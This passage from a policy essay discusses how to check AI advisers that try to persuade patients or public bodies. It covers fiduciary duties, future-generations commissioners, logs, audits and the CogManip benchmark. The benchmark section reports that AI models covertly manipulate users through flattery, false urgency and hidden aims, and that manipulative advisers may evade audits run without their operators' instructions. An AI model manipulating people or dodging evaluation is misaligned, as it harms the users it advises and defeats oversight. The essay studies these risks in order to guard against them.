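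Even a company with no such conflict could make honest mistakes, which a duty of loyalty doesn't forbid. A duty of care would go further, because a company that pressed millions of patients to change their treatment without checking the results could be negligent. But patients would struggle to enforce it. Suppose an adviser wrongly persuades 100 women to refuse the tablets. Ten of them have a stroke or a heart attack, and seven of those ten would have had one even with the tablets. The adviser has harmed three women, but none of the ten can show that she is one of the three, so a patient suing alone would probably lose. A regulator, or patients suing as a group, could use the total.

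The duty fits the water board less well. A fiduciary adviser would owe loyalty to the board or the utility, not to future residents. If the board's interests required deferring the work, the adviser would have to help it do so lawfully.

### Officials who speak for future generations

Several parliaments have appointed officials to argue for people who can't yet vote. These officials do openly what the water board's adviser might do, and their history suggests roughly how much power such advocates can have before the people they advise take it away.

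Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, was its only commissioner. He could demand information from government bodies and give his opinion on bills in most areas of policy, though not defence or foreign affairs. Committees had to allow him reasonable time to prepare one. He had no veto, but the threat of delay gave him influence when the government wanted to pass a bill quickly. When his term ended in 2006 the Knesset didn't replace him, and in 2010 it abolished the post. Members complained about the cost and his power to interfere with their work.

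Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as its first ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He investigated complaints about the environment, could call on others to stop damaging it, and could take part in court cases. When a new constitution took effect in 2012, his office became part of the general human rights ombudsman's office, and his successors became deputies with fewer powers of their own. They have still had some influence. In 2018 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let people drill certain wells without a permit. The deputy had opposed the law as a threat to groundwater.

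Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under its Well-being of Future Generations Act. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how they take account of the long term and makes recommendations. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to reach the same goal. It must also publish its response. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new stretch of the M4 motorway, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019 although a planning inspector had supported it. The first minister cited the road's cost and its effect on the environment, so it is hard to tell how much Howe's opposition mattered. Critics say the Act is too weak because the commissioner can't force public bodies to follow recommendations.

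The official who could hold up legislation lost his post, while Wales still has a commissioner, who can only demand an answer. Three countries are too few to prove that offices with weaker powers last longer, and Hungary changed its ombudsman's office as part of a much larger constitutional overhaul. But the Welsh arrangement suits the water board. If its adviser recommended the pipe programme and the board deferred it, the board would have to publish its reasons, and customers could judge them. The adviser couldn't delay the vote.

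These officials were also easy to hold to account. Each was a named person with a fixed term who argued in public, and a parliament could limit or abolish the office. People who care about future generations may regret what happened in Israel, but an advocate nobody could dismiss would be worse, because it might be wrong. An AI adviser that spoke privately to every member of a parliament would have more chances to persuade than Shoham had, and far fewer people would know what it said.

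### What different checks would miss

A developer could publish its message policy, including when the adviser recommends something, how many times it repeats itself and which techniques it avoids. Such a policy also helps people trust the adviser's advice, provided the developer follows it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) connects the Model Spec with the company's wish for AI that more people can understand and help shape. But a policy describes what a developer intends, and the developer's models may behave differently. A policy can also change quickly, as when OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026 and again in October. Even if a developer follows a sensible policy perfectly, its adviser can still be wrong about the tablets.

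Logs would show whether the adviser kept to the policy. If the company stored the patient's conversations, she could prove what the adviser told her, and an auditor could compare thousands of cases. The auditor might find that the adviser mentions dizziness to 70 per cent of patients who are ready to start but only 40 per cent of those who hesitate, which no single conversation would reveal. But the logs contain people's health problems and family quarrels, so an auditor needs a way to study them without exposing anyone. The logs also stop when the conversation ends, so they won't show who later had a stroke unless someone links them to medical records.

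An independent body could test the adviser before patients use it. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for such tests, with 1,000 scenarios in which an AI assistant talks to a simulated user for four turns. An AI judge scores the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, such as false urgency, faked authority and emotional blackmail. Of the 13 models tested, four (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it was about as capable, which suggests that capable models don't have to be manipulative.

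Life planning, the category closest to the patient's decision, had one of the three highest scores. The models used more than five of the strategies on average in these conversations. Across all 13,000 conversations, they never flatly denied facts or doubled down on a falsehood, but they often flattered users or hid what they were trying to do. Yue and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety training penalizes the blatant methods but not the subtle ones.

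The benchmark can't show how real patients would react, because GPT-4o played both the user and the judge. People also scored 1,680 of the conversations, which helps to check the judge but not the simulated user. Each scenario also gives the assistant a hidden instruction about its main aim, and in further tests DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics changed a great deal with its instructions. An auditor who tested the insurer's model without the insurer's instructions might therefore pass a manipulative adviser. Four-turn conversations are too short to reveal an adviser that wears someone down over months. Because the benchmark tests for covert manipulation, an adviser that argued openly and honestly for the wrong treatment could get an excellent score.

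A company could have its adviser try to persuade some consenting patients, chosen at random, and only inform the rest. An outside body could compare the groups after a month to measure how much the persuasion changed what people did, but only a second comparison several years later would show whether it did them any good. A faster way to expose the danger would be to give the adviser a false briefing about an imaginary product, as in the investment experiment, and count how many volunteers it misled. That would measure how much damage a mistake could do, but not how often the adviser makes one.

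A regulator might instead ban certain techniques, such as appeals to guilt, invented deadlines and messages timed for moments of exhaustion, as the patient's own agreement does. Such bans work best on methods that an inspector can recognise, and the CogManip results suggest that models may drop those methods and keep subtler ones. Limits on quantity, such as two unrequested reminders a month, are easier to enforce and reduce an adviser's influence whether it is right or wrong. But they would also stop a good adviser from contacting a patient who had new symptoms, so they would need an exception for new and urgent information.

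Any auditor can share the adviser's mistakes. Barnes mentions that social media companies trying to stop misinformation removed posts suggesting that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory, a possibility she thinks they were wrong to dismiss as a conspiracy theory. If an auditor used the same medical guidelines as the adviser, it would miss any errors that came from them. She also imagines a rule that AI systems must explain themselves, which companies satisfy by training the systems to give reasons that merely sound plausible.

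Access to rival advisers is a partial answer, because people with different information may notice different errors. Suppose two advisers are each right 60 per cent of the time about a choice between two options, and make their mistakes independently. When they agree, they are right about 69 per cent of the time. That is just above the break-even point of two thirds, although following either one alone would do harm on average. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, they are right about 94 per cent of the time when they agree.

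If the advisers always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds no evidence. The patient may also ignore the second opinion, or look for an adviser that tells her to wait. The water board could do better by having a customers' group choose a second adviser and publishing both advisers' arguments before the vote. But two products with different names can run on the same model, so the board would need to know which model each adviser uses before treating their agreement as evidence.
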